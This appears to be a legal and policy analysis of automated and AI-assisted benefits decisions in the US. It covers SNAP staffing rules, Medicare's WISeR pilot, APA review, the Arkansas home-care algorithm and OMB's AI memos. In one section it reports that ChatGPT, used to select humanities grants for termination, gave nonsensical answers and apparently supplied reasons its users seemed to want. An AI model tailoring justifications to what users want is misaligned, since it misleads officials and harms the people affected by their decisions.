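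In SNAP, merit staff must interview applicants, decide who qualifies and for how much, and make any change to a case that could affect either. According to *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), from USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, a contractor may compare the mother's file with a payroll database and create an alert, but a merit caseworker must follow it up. Contractors may tell her why the state denied her application, but they may not issue eligibility notices. The agency adopted these limits after states used contractors who knew too little about the program and passed cases through too many hands, which caused heavy financial losses and harmed applicants. A state that breaks the rule can lose federal money for its administrative costs.

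If the same limits apply to software, it can prepare a denial but not issue one. Ho and colleagues describe a study, commissioned by the Food and Nutrition Service, of bots, which follow fixed steps. It found that bots could organize a case for a worker but could not authorize, deny or change benefits, because a merit worker must make the final decision. Ho and colleagues point out that the words "final decision" do not appear in the regulation.

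USDA's list of state bots is hard to reconcile with the study. The department's 2025 memo requires bots to comply with the merit staffing rules, yet it accepts a Texas bot that sends termination notices after a death, and bots in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico that process reports of no change. None of these bots has room for discretion. The memo defines such automation as following "rule-based, non-discretionary logic", and says Georgia's virtual agents leave updates that need judgment to merit workers. A state's request to use AI must also explain how the tool would affect merit workers' duties.

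The Labor Department has given states conflicting instructions on automating unemployment insurance decisions. Its 2012 handbook acknowledges that some states automatically decide issues such as whether a claimant looked for work. It allows this if the facts "lead to only one conclusion" and otherwise requires an adjudicator. A 2021 letter reserves eligibility decisions for merit staff and bars automated systems from deciding that someone committed fraud or received an overpayment. Ho and colleagues argue that such contradictions leave states to choose between breaking staffing rules and missing payment deadlines.

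Federal officials have called deciding Medicaid eligibility an inherently governmental function that government agencies must perform. That limits outsourcing but does not require a civil servant to examine every case. Medicaid's renewal rule, 42 CFR 435.916, encourages automation. If reliable data already show that someone still qualifies, the state must renew her coverage without asking her for anything. Otherwise, the state must contact her and give her a chance to respond before it ends her coverage.

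The merit staffing rule may be weakening. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods unless another law or regulation said otherwise. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) says the agency is still considering what this means for SNAP, but meanwhile invites states to propose demonstration projects in which workers other than civil servants certify households. The memo doesn't address software, but if SNAP no longer reserved certification for civil servants, it would be harder to argue that the merit staffing rule keeps software from deciding cases.

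### Medical reviews and state laws

Medicare, the federal health program for older people and some people with disabilities, separates recommending from deciding more clearly in its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot, which has run in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington since January 2026. Private companies review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026) describes their process as AI together with human clinical review. When the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced the pilot in 2025, it said licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision that a request did not meet Medicare's coverage rules.

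WISeR concerns whether Medicare will pay for a treatment, not whether someone qualifies for Medicare. A refusal at this stage is not yet a formal denial of payment. The doctor can resubmit the request, or provide the treatment and appeal if Medicare then refuses to pay. A patient who gives up after the first refusal never reaches the appeal stage.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures such as the speed of decisions. Suppose a company's share is 10 percent and a treatment costs $5,000. The company earns $500 before any adjustment if it refuses the request and the patient goes without the treatment, and nothing if it approves the request. The clinician who refuses the request works for the company, so requiring a human to decide does not ensure that the decision is impartial.

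Medicaid has a similar rule for the private health plans that many states pay to provide coverage. Under 42 CFR 438.210, a person with appropriate expertise must make any decision to refuse a service or authorize less than was requested. The rule does not require this for approvals.

State laws that require human review also mostly concern health insurance. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and has required a physician or another qualified professional to make that judgment. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part, but neither state's law specifies who must decide a SNAP case.

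New York's LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), as signed in December 2024, required continuing human review when state agencies used automated systems to deliver public assistance. The legislature narrowed it within months. The amended law mainly requires agencies to disclose the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state to keep an inventory of its AI systems, so it gives benefits claimants little basis for demanding a human decision.

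### Why a denial might need a person when an approval does not

Medicaid renewal rules, WISeR and California's insurance law all make it easier for software to approve than to deny. The four arguments for this difference concern harm, legal authority, unusual facts and accountability.

A wrongful cut does harm quickly. If the mother loses $400 of food aid this month, she may fall behind on rent, and back payments after a successful appeal will not undo an eviction. A wrongful approval mostly costs the public money. It can hurt her too, because households may have to repay SNAP overpayments even when the agency made the mistake, but she has food in the meantime and can arrange repayment later.

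Slow human decisions also harm applicants. Ho and colleagues report that unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims during the pandemic, and more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits during much of 2020. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent.

Automating approvals gives staff more time for the remaining applications, which is a strong reason to do it. Suppose an office has 500 staff hours for 1,000 applications, or 30 minutes each. If software correctly approves 600 of them, staff can spend 75 minutes on each of the other 400. The case for automating denials is weaker, and it depends on whether the person already receives benefits. Someone receiving food aid keeps it while a worker considers whether to end it. A new applicant gets nothing while she waits, so a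 long queue for human review can hurt her as much as a quick wrong denial.

The argument from legal authority is that the law gives officials, not software, the power to decide. The Food and Nutrition Act refers to the "personnel" who certify households, and software is not personnel. Yet agencies have for years used software with fixed rules to end benefits. Ohio, for example, worked with the consulting firm Deloitte on a bot to automate tasks including discontinuing benefits. When officials set a rule that a one-person household's benefits stop at death, they decide every such case, and the bot only carries out their decision. That reasoning works for software with fixed rules, but not for a model that learns from past cases. Such a model might count three shift changes in six months against a household even though no official decided that it should.

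Software can also miss facts that its designers did not anticipate. If the wages that pushed the household over the limit belong to the mother's 16-year-old son, who is still at school, SNAP generally ignores them, and a designer who knows that rule can program it. The software would have no exception for a problem nobody had thought of, such as an employer reporting two workers' pay under one number, but a caseworker could discover it by asking an open question.

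Caseworkers miss unusual facts too, and the high rate of faulty SNAP denials shows that human decisions can't be assumed to be reliable. Human review helps here mainly when it brings in new information, because a worker who has only the software's data and contacts nobody has little chance of finding the employer's mistake.

The last argument is about accountability. Pasquale draws on the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that people who judge others should be open to judgment under the same process. They think this matters even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Accountability also requires someone who can explain the decision. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who challenged Arkansas's algorithm for setting home care hours, told Axios that the state used it for over a year and a half before anyone on staff could explain how it worked.

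A signature alone does not provide that explanation. An official who signs 200 terminations in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and experiments on rubber-stamping give further reason to doubt the value of the signature. Officials can also be answerable for decisions they never signed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case about Michigan's MiDAS system, state officials argued that the software, rather than their own actions, had caused the harm. A federal appeals court rejected this argument because they had "implemented and oversaw" the system. Accountability therefore requires someone who understands the system and can correct its decisions, but not necessarily a signature on every letter.

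These arguments justify more caution about denials, especially terminations, but not a ban on all automated denials. Any rule that treats denials differently must define them carefully. If the mother is due $400 a month and software awards her $250, the letter looks like an approval, but she has lost $150. Medicaid's rule for health plans also covers decisions to authorize less than the patient requested. Without a similar provision, an agency could avoid human review by approving everyone for less than they are due.

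### *Heckler v. Campbell*: when a fixed table decides

*Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) is the strongest challenge to the view that a person must judge every part of a denial. Carmen Campbell applied for disability benefits after a back problem and high blood pressure forced her to stop working as a hotel maid. The Social Security Administration had to decide whether she could do other work.

The agency used to rely on experts to testify in each case about what jobs were available, and their answers were sometimes inconsistent. In 1978 it replaced much of this testimony with published tables. An official first determines a person's physical capacity, age, education and work experience. If those four findings match a row in a table, the official uses the result listed there to decide whether the person is disabled.

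A hearing judge found that Campbell, who was 52, could do light work. The table then required him to find that she was not disabled. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had to identify specific jobs she could do, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The number of jobs in the country for people with certain abilities does not depend on Campbell herself, so the agency could settle that question once, by a general rule, instead of at every hearing.

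The agency still had to determine Campbell's own abilities from evidence at a hearing, and she could offer evidence that the table did not apply to her. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall wrote separately to stress that the hearing judge must actively draw out the relevant facts.

Once the judge had made the four findings, looking up Campbell's row in the table required no judgment, so a computer could have done it without disadvantaging her. But the ruling gives much less support for using an AI model that skips those findings and predicts whether someone is disabled. Because the agency had adopted the tables openly as regulations, Campbell could see which finding decided her case and dispute it, which she could not have done with an unexplained score.

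German law draws a similar line, letting agencies fully automate some decisions when the law leaves them no discretion. The Labor Department's test of whether the facts lead to only one conclusion also resembles the reasoning in *Campbell*. Ho and colleagues warn that the Labor Department's line would be hard to police, and the difficulty often lies in the facts. If a claimant answers "no" when an online form asks whether he looked for work, the facts seem to lead to only one conclusion. That changes if he was in the hospital and the form never asked why he hadn't looked.

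The mother's SNAP case contains questions of both kinds:

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| What is the income limit for a household of three? | A general rule |
| How does the state convert weekly pay into monthly income? | A general rule, such as multiplying by 4.3 |
| Does her $900 paycheck cover one week or two? | Evidence about her, which software can often read from a clear pay stub |
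| Will her extra shifts continue? | Judgment, after someone asks her or her manager |
| Did she have a good reason for missing a deadline? | Judgment, after hearing her explanation |
| Did she hide the extra hours on purpose? | Judgment about her knowledge and intent |

If a recipient reports a permanent raise herself and agrees with the monthly figure, the agency only has to do the arithmetic. Software could then send the notice with little added risk, if the program's staffing rules allow it and she can still appeal. If a database is the only evidence of the raise, a worker should contact her before her benefits stop. Questions of intent need the most care, because an error there can turn a dispute over a few weeks' pay into an accusation of fraud.

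## Reasons and records: court review under the Administrative Procedure Act

A court can properly review an adverse decision only if it knows what the agency relied on and why, whoever made the decision. For federal agencies, the main law on this is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute that governs how they make rules and decide cases, and how courts review both. The APA adds to the Constitution's due process protections in two ways. It covers first-time applicants, whereas due process mainly protects people who already receive a benefit. It also lets a court consider whether the decision itself was reasonable, in addition to the fair procedure that due process requires.

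Because the APA binds only federal agencies, the mother of two must challenge her state's SNAP office under the state's version of the Act, which may differ. The federal Act can still affect a state program indirectly, since USDA's approval of a state's AI tool is a federal decision. In 2018 a federal court used the APA to set aside the federal health department's approval of Kentucky's Medicaid work requirements, because the department had not adequately considered whether the plan would help the state provide health coverage. A similar suit could challenge USDA's approval of an AI tool if the agency had not adequately considered the tool's errors, but it would not decide any individual's benefits.

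A person can challenge the decision in her own case and may get the benefit if she wins. She can also challenge the agency's adoption of the system, and a win there may stop the agency from using it on anyone.

### The reasons for an individual denial

Suppose the mother applies for one of the subsidized home loans that USDA makes directly to low-income buyers in rural areas. The APA applies because a federal agency makes the decision. Under 5 U.S.C. 555(e), an agency that denies a written application must promptly notify the applicant. It must also give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless it is affirming an earlier denial or the reason is obvious. A sentence or two can be enough. This duty covers denials of requests, so it applies less clearly when an agency ends a benefit on its own initiative.

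Section 706 tells courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The judge doesn't decide the benefits application afresh. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a federal agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The agency doubted that automatic belts would work but never considered requiring airbags alone, which was one reason the Court found its decision arbitrary. An agency also acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, contradicts the evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to reflect expert judgment.

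In court, an agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave when it made the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from stock they bought during its reorganization. The commission cited principles from earlier court cases, but the Supreme Court found that those cases did not support the refusal. The Court would not uphold the refusal on other grounds the commission might have used, and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result for different reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947. An agency's lawyers therefore can't defend a badly reasoned denial with new reasons in court, but the agency can often issue the denial again with better ones.

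### When the only reason is a score

Suppose USDA's letter tells the mother only that her application received a risk score of 83 and the cutoff is 70. A model trained on past loans produced the score, and nobody at the department can say which facts raised it.

The letter states a result but no fact she can dispute, so a court could find that it lacks even a brief statement of grounds. The denial is even more vulnerable under section 706. The loan program's rules concern matters such as her income, credit history and ability to repay, not her resemblance to past borrowers. If USDA does not know what produced her score, it can't show a rational connection between her circumstances and the denial, or rule out that an irrelevant fact made the score worse.

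USDA would also have to produce its record. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, explained that the record is everything the decision-makers considered, "directly or indirectly". For the mother's loan, it should include the data that went into the model, the score, the cutoff and any accuracy tests the department relied on. If the vendor has since updated the model and nobody kept the old version, USDA may be unable to reproduce the score it is defending.

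Suppose USDA's lawyers then argue that her pay was too low to cover the repayments anyway. Even if they are right, that was not the department's reason, and under *Chenery* the court should send the case back. Technical explanations that the agency produces after a lawsuit starts are harder to judge. An analyst could change one input at a time in a saved copy of the model to see which facts changed the score. The results would be evidence, though only approximate, of how the department made its original decision, so USDA could reasonably argue that *Chenery* allows them. If the department instead asked a language model to write a justification, that would be a new reason.

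A statistical model does not automatically fail this kind of review. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. USDA would have a much stronger case if a published rule made predicted default a ground for refusal and the department had tested the model on applicants with changing shifts and recorded the main factors behind each score. The score of 83 is a problem because neither the applicant nor the court can check it. A federal court in Texas raised a similar due process objection to a secret algorithm that scored Houston teachers, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*, a 2020 report by Brown, Richardson and colleagues for the Center for Democracy & Technology.

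Human review can help by producing reasons that a court can assess. For example, a loan officer might read the file and write that repayments would take half the applicant's income. But that has to be the officer's real reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the explanation appeared "contrived". An official who accepts a score without checking it, then has a language model draft plausible grounds, risks the same objection.

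### The grants ended with help from ChatGPT

Courts have still issued few rulings on federal agencies' use of AI in individual decisions. The most detailed, McMahon's opinion of May 2026, concerns humanities grants rather than welfare benefits. In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two staff members from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to help select them. They gave it short project descriptions and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They did not define DEI or read the grant applications, and they limited each answer to 120 characters.

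ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. The endowment's acting chair, whose name was on the termination letters, did not know that the staff had used ChatGPT. He later agreed that some of its explanations made no sense. One version of the letter, which did not mention ChatGPT, told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities."

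The government first gave the court a record of 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants had been chosen. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to add what was missing, and the roughly 3,700 documents it added revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons because the staff seemed to want them. The same could happen when an agency asks a language model to justify denying benefits.

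The government argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had classified the projects by viewpoint. PBS reported that the judge disagreed, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument." She also found no evidence that the two staff members had meaningfully reviewed its explanations.

McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She did not decide the APA claim, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether an ordinary federal court could hear such a claim about grant money. The ruling therefore does not establish that relying on ChatGPT is arbitrary under the APA. It is most useful to benefits claimants as a warning that an AI tool's role in a denial may not appear in the denial letter or in the agency's first version of the record.

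### The separate route for Social Security

People denied Social Security benefits generally sue under a different statute, 42 U.S.C. 405(g), and have 60 days after the agency's final decision to do so. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if they are supported by "substantial evidence," meaning enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have decided differently. An unfavorable decision must discuss the evidence and give reasons in understandable language. Courts also apply the *Chenery* rule in these cases.

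Because this test concentrates on the evidence in the file, a court may never consider how a tool influenced the decision. Suppose software summarizes 900 pages of medical records for the official who hears a disability claim, but leaves out an important scan. If the written decision cites enough other evidence, a court may uphold it unless the claimant's lawyer notices the omission. Other uses of software leave even less trace in a decision. For example, Martin and colleagues note that the agency has grouped similar cases so that adjudicators can process them together.

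An agency also does not automatically lose because it relied on undisclosed data. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified about how many jobs a former construction worker could do but refused to hand over the private surveys behind the figures. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that such a refusal does not automatically prevent the testimony from being substantial evidence. Judges must weigh the testimony case by case and may count the refusal against the expert. An agency could cite *Biestek* to defend a vendor's secret score, but the comparison is imperfect because a claimant can't question a score the way Biestek's lawyer could question the expert.

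### When a model becomes a rule

A challenge to the system itself often depends on whether the agency has made a new rule. The APA defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect "designed to implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron argues that computer code can meet this definition because it applies a general policy to many future cases, and Brown and colleagues agree. To make such a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, accept public comments and explain its final choice.

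The Act exempts several kinds of rules, including rules about an agency's own procedures. *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2025), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives examples of changes that were only procedural and changes that were not. The tax agency changed only its procedure when it began checking returns for certain required information at filing instead of afterwards, because taxpayers' obligations stayed the same. When a transport regulator stopped telling carriers that a competitor had applied for emergency permission to serve an area, the carriers lost their chance to object, and a court treated the change as more than procedural.

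By that reasoning, the same score can require different treatment depending on how the agency uses it:

| What happens when a score exceeds 70 | Is it probably a substantive rule? |
|---|---|
| A worker opens the file sooner | No, because everyone must still meet the same conditions |
| The applicant must send extra documents | Uncertain, because the eligibility test is unchanged but the burden is greater |
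| The agency denies the application | Yes, because the cutoff works as a condition of eligibility |

Lowering the cutoff from 70 to 60 would then be a new rule too. It is less clear whether retraining the model would create a new rule, because retraining could change who qualifies without any official choosing a new standard. Martin and colleagues think public consultation makes sense for automatic case processing, where people could also learn about the criteria, but not for software that finds supporting documents.

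### The exemption for benefits

Even a cutoff that decides eligibility may not need public comment. Section 553(a)(2) exempts matters relating to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". In 1971 the federal health department promised not to use this exemption, a policy known as the Richardson Waiver. Courts treated the promise as binding and sometimes invalidated rules the department made without comment. In 1982 the department proposed giving itself more freedom but never adopted the change.

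The Department of Health and Human Services withdrew the promise in March 2025. *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) argued that the waiver added costs and made it harder to adapt quickly. The department may still invite comments on benefit rules but no longer has to, "except as otherwise required by law". That exception covers Medicare, which has its own comment requirement. The Supreme Court enforced that requirement in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019), after the department changed its calculation of hospital payments without asking for comments. The withdrawal does not cover the Social Security Administration, which left the department in 1995.

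GAO concluded in August 2025 that the withdrawal had taken away a right that the public could enforce in court. It found that the new policy was a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department had not done so because it considered the change purely procedural. Challengers can use GAO's decision to argue that the old promise still applies, although the decision does not bind the courts.

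Exempt agencies must still publish their general eligibility rules. Under section 552 of the APA, an agency that fails to publish such a rule as required can't use it against someone who did not otherwise know about it. *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) is an example. Ramon Ruiz, a member of what is now the Tohono O'odham Nation, lived about 15 miles from its reservation in Arizona and worked at a copper mine. When a strike left him without pay, he applied to the Bureau of Indian Affairs for general assistance. The bureau refused because its internal manual limited aid to people living on reservations.

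The bureau had never published that limit in the Federal Register, and the Supreme Court held that the bureau could not use it against Ruiz. The bureau could ration scarce money, but only through standards that people could know about, not on "an ad hoc basis". The Court relied partly on the bureau's manual, which required it to publish its eligibility requirements, so it is unclear how far the ruling extends to other agencies. Still, a cutoff that decides who qualifies but exists only in a vendor's software settings closely resembles the bureau's unpublished limit.

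### Arkansas: an algorithm missing from the notice

States have their own rulemaking laws, which have stopped at least one benefits algorithm. For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgment to set the hours of home care that Medicaid gave people with severe physical disabilities. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers with fixed hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. The average cut was 43 percent, according to Brown and colleagues.

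The state had announced changes to its Medicaid program, but its public notice did not mention the new method. Seven people sued in January 2017, and a trial court temporarily stopped the state from using the algorithm to reduce their hours. The Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). According to the legal research site Midpage (2017), the court found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the notice was inadequate. It also found that they had suffered harm that money could not repair, such as going without food and staying in soiled clothes, so they did not have to finish the agency's appeals process before suing.

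In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. Within days the state issued an emergency rule that used the same method. Arkansas law lets an agency issue emergency rules without public notice if it finds an "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare, or needs to comply with federal law. Griffen blocked the emergency rule and held the agency in contempt. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two because the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's order.

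The state then went through the full public process, and Griffen lifted his ban. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the supreme court dismissed the state's appeal against the ban that year because the new rule had left nothing to decide. By then the comment process had given opponents another chance to object. Brown and colleagues report that public criticism led the state to overhaul the tool, and that the legislature soon forced the agency to abandon it. The litigation preserved many people's care in the meantime, but the courts ruled against the state because of the missing notice. Unlike the federal court in Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, they did not strike down the algorithm for producing unreliable results.

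### Obstacles to getting a ruling

The APA generally allows suits only over final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a decision is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A flag or risk score usually does neither, so the mother would have to wait for USDA to refuse her loan before suing. Fraud referrals raise harder questions. Someone challenging a whole system must also identify a specific decision, such as a memo adopting the cutoff. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to treat an agency's general way of running a program as a single action open to challenge.

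Someone challenging an agency's decision may also have to use the agency's own appeals before suing. Under *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the APA requires this only if another statute or an agency rule does. A separate statute requires it for USDA loans. Social Security claimants must also normally finish the agency's appeals, but the Court made an exception in *Bowen v. City of New York* (1986). The agency had denied disability claims under an undisclosed internal policy, so the Court excused claimants who had missed appeal deadlines or the 60-day limit for suing. People whom an agency rejected because of a hidden cutoff could make the same argument.

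Courts can't use the APA to review matters that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. This limit seldom protects a benefit denial from review, because eligibility rules give the court a standard to apply. It could protect an agency's choice of which files to investigate, since often no law sets a standard for that choice. The White House budget office's AI guidance could supply one only if courts were willing to enforce it.

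Trade secrecy can prevent a claimant from learning that she has a case. Brown and colleagues point out that a protective order like the one the Idaho court suggested helps only people who are already suing, not someone who is still deciding whether to appeal. Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and software can count as a record, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information. Requests can also take a long time. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about Medicare's WISeR pilot. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reported on newly obtained records in October, seven months later. A Social Security claimant who needed similar records to decide whether to sue would have had only 60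 days.

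## High-impact AI: what the White House budget office requires

The White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies what to do before and while they use an AI tool, whereas the APA lets a court examine a decision after an agency has made it. The office's current instructions are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an April memo known as M-25-21. The memo binds federal agencies such as the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, but most of its safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI.

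### When an AI tool counts as high-impact

An AI tool is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition includes effects on access to critical government resources or services. An agency therefore has to assess how much the decision affects the person and how much the decision relies on the tool.

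For benefits, the memo largely settles how much the decision matters. It lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including:

- deciding requests for federal benefits and loans;
- determining whether someone still qualifies for an ongoing benefit;
- detecting fraud or attempted fraud against government services;
- deciding penalties "in the context of government benefits".

Another entry covers the allocation of care in public insurance, which seems to describe Medicare's WISeR pilot.

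It is harder to establish how heavily a decision relies on the tool. The memo refers to "a" principal basis, so a tool can qualify even if the official also relied on something else. It also says a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an official's signature does not by itself remove a tool from the category. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis, and a footnote says AI can contribute to a benefits decision without being one. An agency can therefore avoid the safeguards by concluding that its officials do not rely on the tool enough to make it a principal basis.

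The mother's application for a USDA home loan has a risk score of 83, and the cutoff is 70. If software refuses every applicant above 70, the score is plainly a principal basis for the refusal. The same is true if a loan officer sees only the score and signs the refusal. If the officer calculates the repayments from the mother's pay stubs and finds them too high, the department could argue that this calculation decided the case.

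The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, made a similar argument in an August 2026 memo about hiring rather than benefits. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work. OPM reasoned that the official's review then supplies "the decision's own justification", but acknowledged that human oversight alone would not be enough.

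This reasoning is sound if the review is genuine, but the agency classifies the tool before anyone has shown that it is. Once an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, the memo no longer requires it to test the tool, train the reviewers or monitor the results, so the agency may never collect the evidence that would reveal rubber-stamping. FedScoop reported that agencies have often treated a tool as not high-impact because it does not make the decision directly. The EU AI Act is stricter because human involvement does not lower a system's risk class.

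An agency that says it doesn't rely on a tool's recommendations could test that claim, though the memo does not require it to. Suppose the tool recommends refusing 200 loan applications, and officers see the recommendation for a random 100 of them. If they refuse 95 of those and 60 of the others, the recommendation probably added about 35 refusals, and the agency could hardly deny relying on it. If they refuse 62 and 60, their own review more likely explains the refusals.

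### Testing, oversight and appeal

Before using a high-impact tool, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment must cover the tool's purpose, its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators, and let users and the public give feedback where appropriate. If the agency does not follow these practices, it must stop using the tool.

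The oversight requirement is much less specific. Agencies must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases". The memo does not define "suitable" or require an official to approve each denial. Agencies must also have a fail-safe that minimizes significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". In a benefits program, a fail-safe might keep payments going until an official reviews the case.

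The memo requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". It does not say when an appeal would be inappropriate or how many days count as timely. An agency can use its existing appeals process, so the requirement adds little for Social Security claimants, who already have a right to a hearing. The memo also allows human review to come after an adverse decision takes effect.

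### What the 2025 memo changed

M-25-21 replaced the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The earlier memo called AI that affected access to benefits "rights-impacting". M-25-21 keeps much of the earlier memo's structure, including impact assessments, testing and monitoring, but drops several protections for individuals.

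| Safeguard | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person harmed | The agency must tell people when its use of AI results in an adverse decision about them | No such duty | Dropped |
| Human consideration | Timely human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable; other human oversight if no appeal is available | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Kept, without the fallback |
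| Choosing a human instead | A convenient way to opt out, where practicable | An option to leave a pilot, when possible | Dropped outside pilots |
| Training | Must address problems such as automation bias | Must help operators interpret and act on the output | Weakened |
| Limits on AI acting alone | The agency must identify decisions that need additional human oversight | Human oversight must be "suitable" | Weakened |
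| Exempting a use on the list | Only the agency's chief AI officer may do so, after a written risk assessment | Another official may do so by notifying the chief AI officer in writing | Weakened |

The loss of notice matters most to someone deciding whether to appeal. M-24-10 required notice for decisions such as denying benefits or "deeming a transaction fraudulent." The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and any right to appeal. Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024, so the duty applied for about four months before the new memo removed it.

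Other laws still require agencies to give reasons for many denials, but an agency can give a reason without mentioning AI, as happened with the humanities grants. If the mother does not know that software read her pay stub, she has less reason to ask what figure it recorded. But telling her only that the agency used AI would not help her find a mistake. M-24-10 said explanations should be meaningful and useful, but it did not require an explanation where no other law did.

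The right to opt out was always limited. Agencies did not have to offer it for tools used only to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, though such tools can lead to some of the most serious adverse decisions. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive it if a human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. The right still let some applicants avoid a faulty tool without first proving it was faulty.

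The list of presumed uses changed less visibly. Under M-24-10, a listed use counted if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, unless the agency showed that the AI was not a principal basis for that outcome. M-25-21 applies the presumption only when the AI is a principal basis. A tool that ranks loan applications for closer examination might significantly influence who gets a loan, but an agency can now more easily argue that the presumption does not apply to it.

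M-24-10 also required agencies to consider how both the AI and the people using it might cause a system to fail. M-25-21 omits that instruction and the reference to automation bias. Neither memo required agencies to measure the catch rate, so an agency could comply with either one without knowing how many wrong denials its reviewers stopped.

### Uses that escape the requirements

The memo's definition of AI excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which leaves out most rules engines, however much harm they can do. If a federal agency's rules engine treated paychecks issued every two weeks as weekly, it would misstate many people's income, but the memo would not require the agency to test it. The memo would cover a simple statistical model that affected far fewer people, because under its definition no system is too simple to count as AI.

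One reason for the distinction is that officials can read and correct a written rule more easily than a pattern learned from data. But a faulty rule can affect thousands of cases before anyone looks for the mistake.

Many systems combine both kinds of software, and the memo applies only to the part that uses AI. If a language model reads the mother's pay stub and a rules engine calculates her income, the memo covers only the reading. If the model records the wrong pay period, its output decides the case, but an agency might still call the reading clerical work rather than a principal basis for the decision.

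Pilots are exempt too. A pilot must have "limited scale and duration", but the memo sets no maximum number of people or months. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must apply the usual safeguards where practicable. People should be able to opt in and out "when possible". M-24-10 encouraged pilots but did not exempt those that affected real people. The exemption makes it easier for an agency to try a tool before paying for a full rollout, but losing a benefit during a pilot harms someone as much as losing it after the rollout.

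A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. The agency must generally publish a summary. M-24-10 had almost the same rule.

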